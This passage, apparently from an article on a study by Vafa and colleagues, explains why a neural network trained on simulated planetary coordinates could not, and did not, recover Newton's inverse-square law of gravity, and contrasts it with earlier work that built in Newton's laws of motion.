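However, even an ideal reasoner could not have worked out the full force on an unfamiliar planet from the coordinates in the orbit test. The simulation left out the planets' pull on one another, so Kepler's description of the orbits, which doesn't involve force, would predict the positions as well as Newton's. A planet's mass also cancels out of the equation for its orbit, as an apple's does for its fall. The coordinates could reveal the mass only through the Sun's slight wobble, but the researchers rounded positions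 to steps of about 0.014 times the Earth-Sun distance, which is more than the full width of the wobble Jupiter causes.

This explains only part of the network's failure. An orbit's size and period determine the sun's mass, and the data include the distance. An ideal reasoner could therefore have found that the force weakens with the square of the distance, even without knowing the planet's mass. That relationship doesn't appear in the network's answers, although a search for formulas can easily return nonsense when the predictions are poor.

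In an earlier experiment that Vafa and colleagues cite, a different kind of network did recover Newton's law of gravity from orbital data. Its designers had built in Newton's laws of motion, which relate force to acceleration, so the network only had to find how gravity depends on mass and distance.
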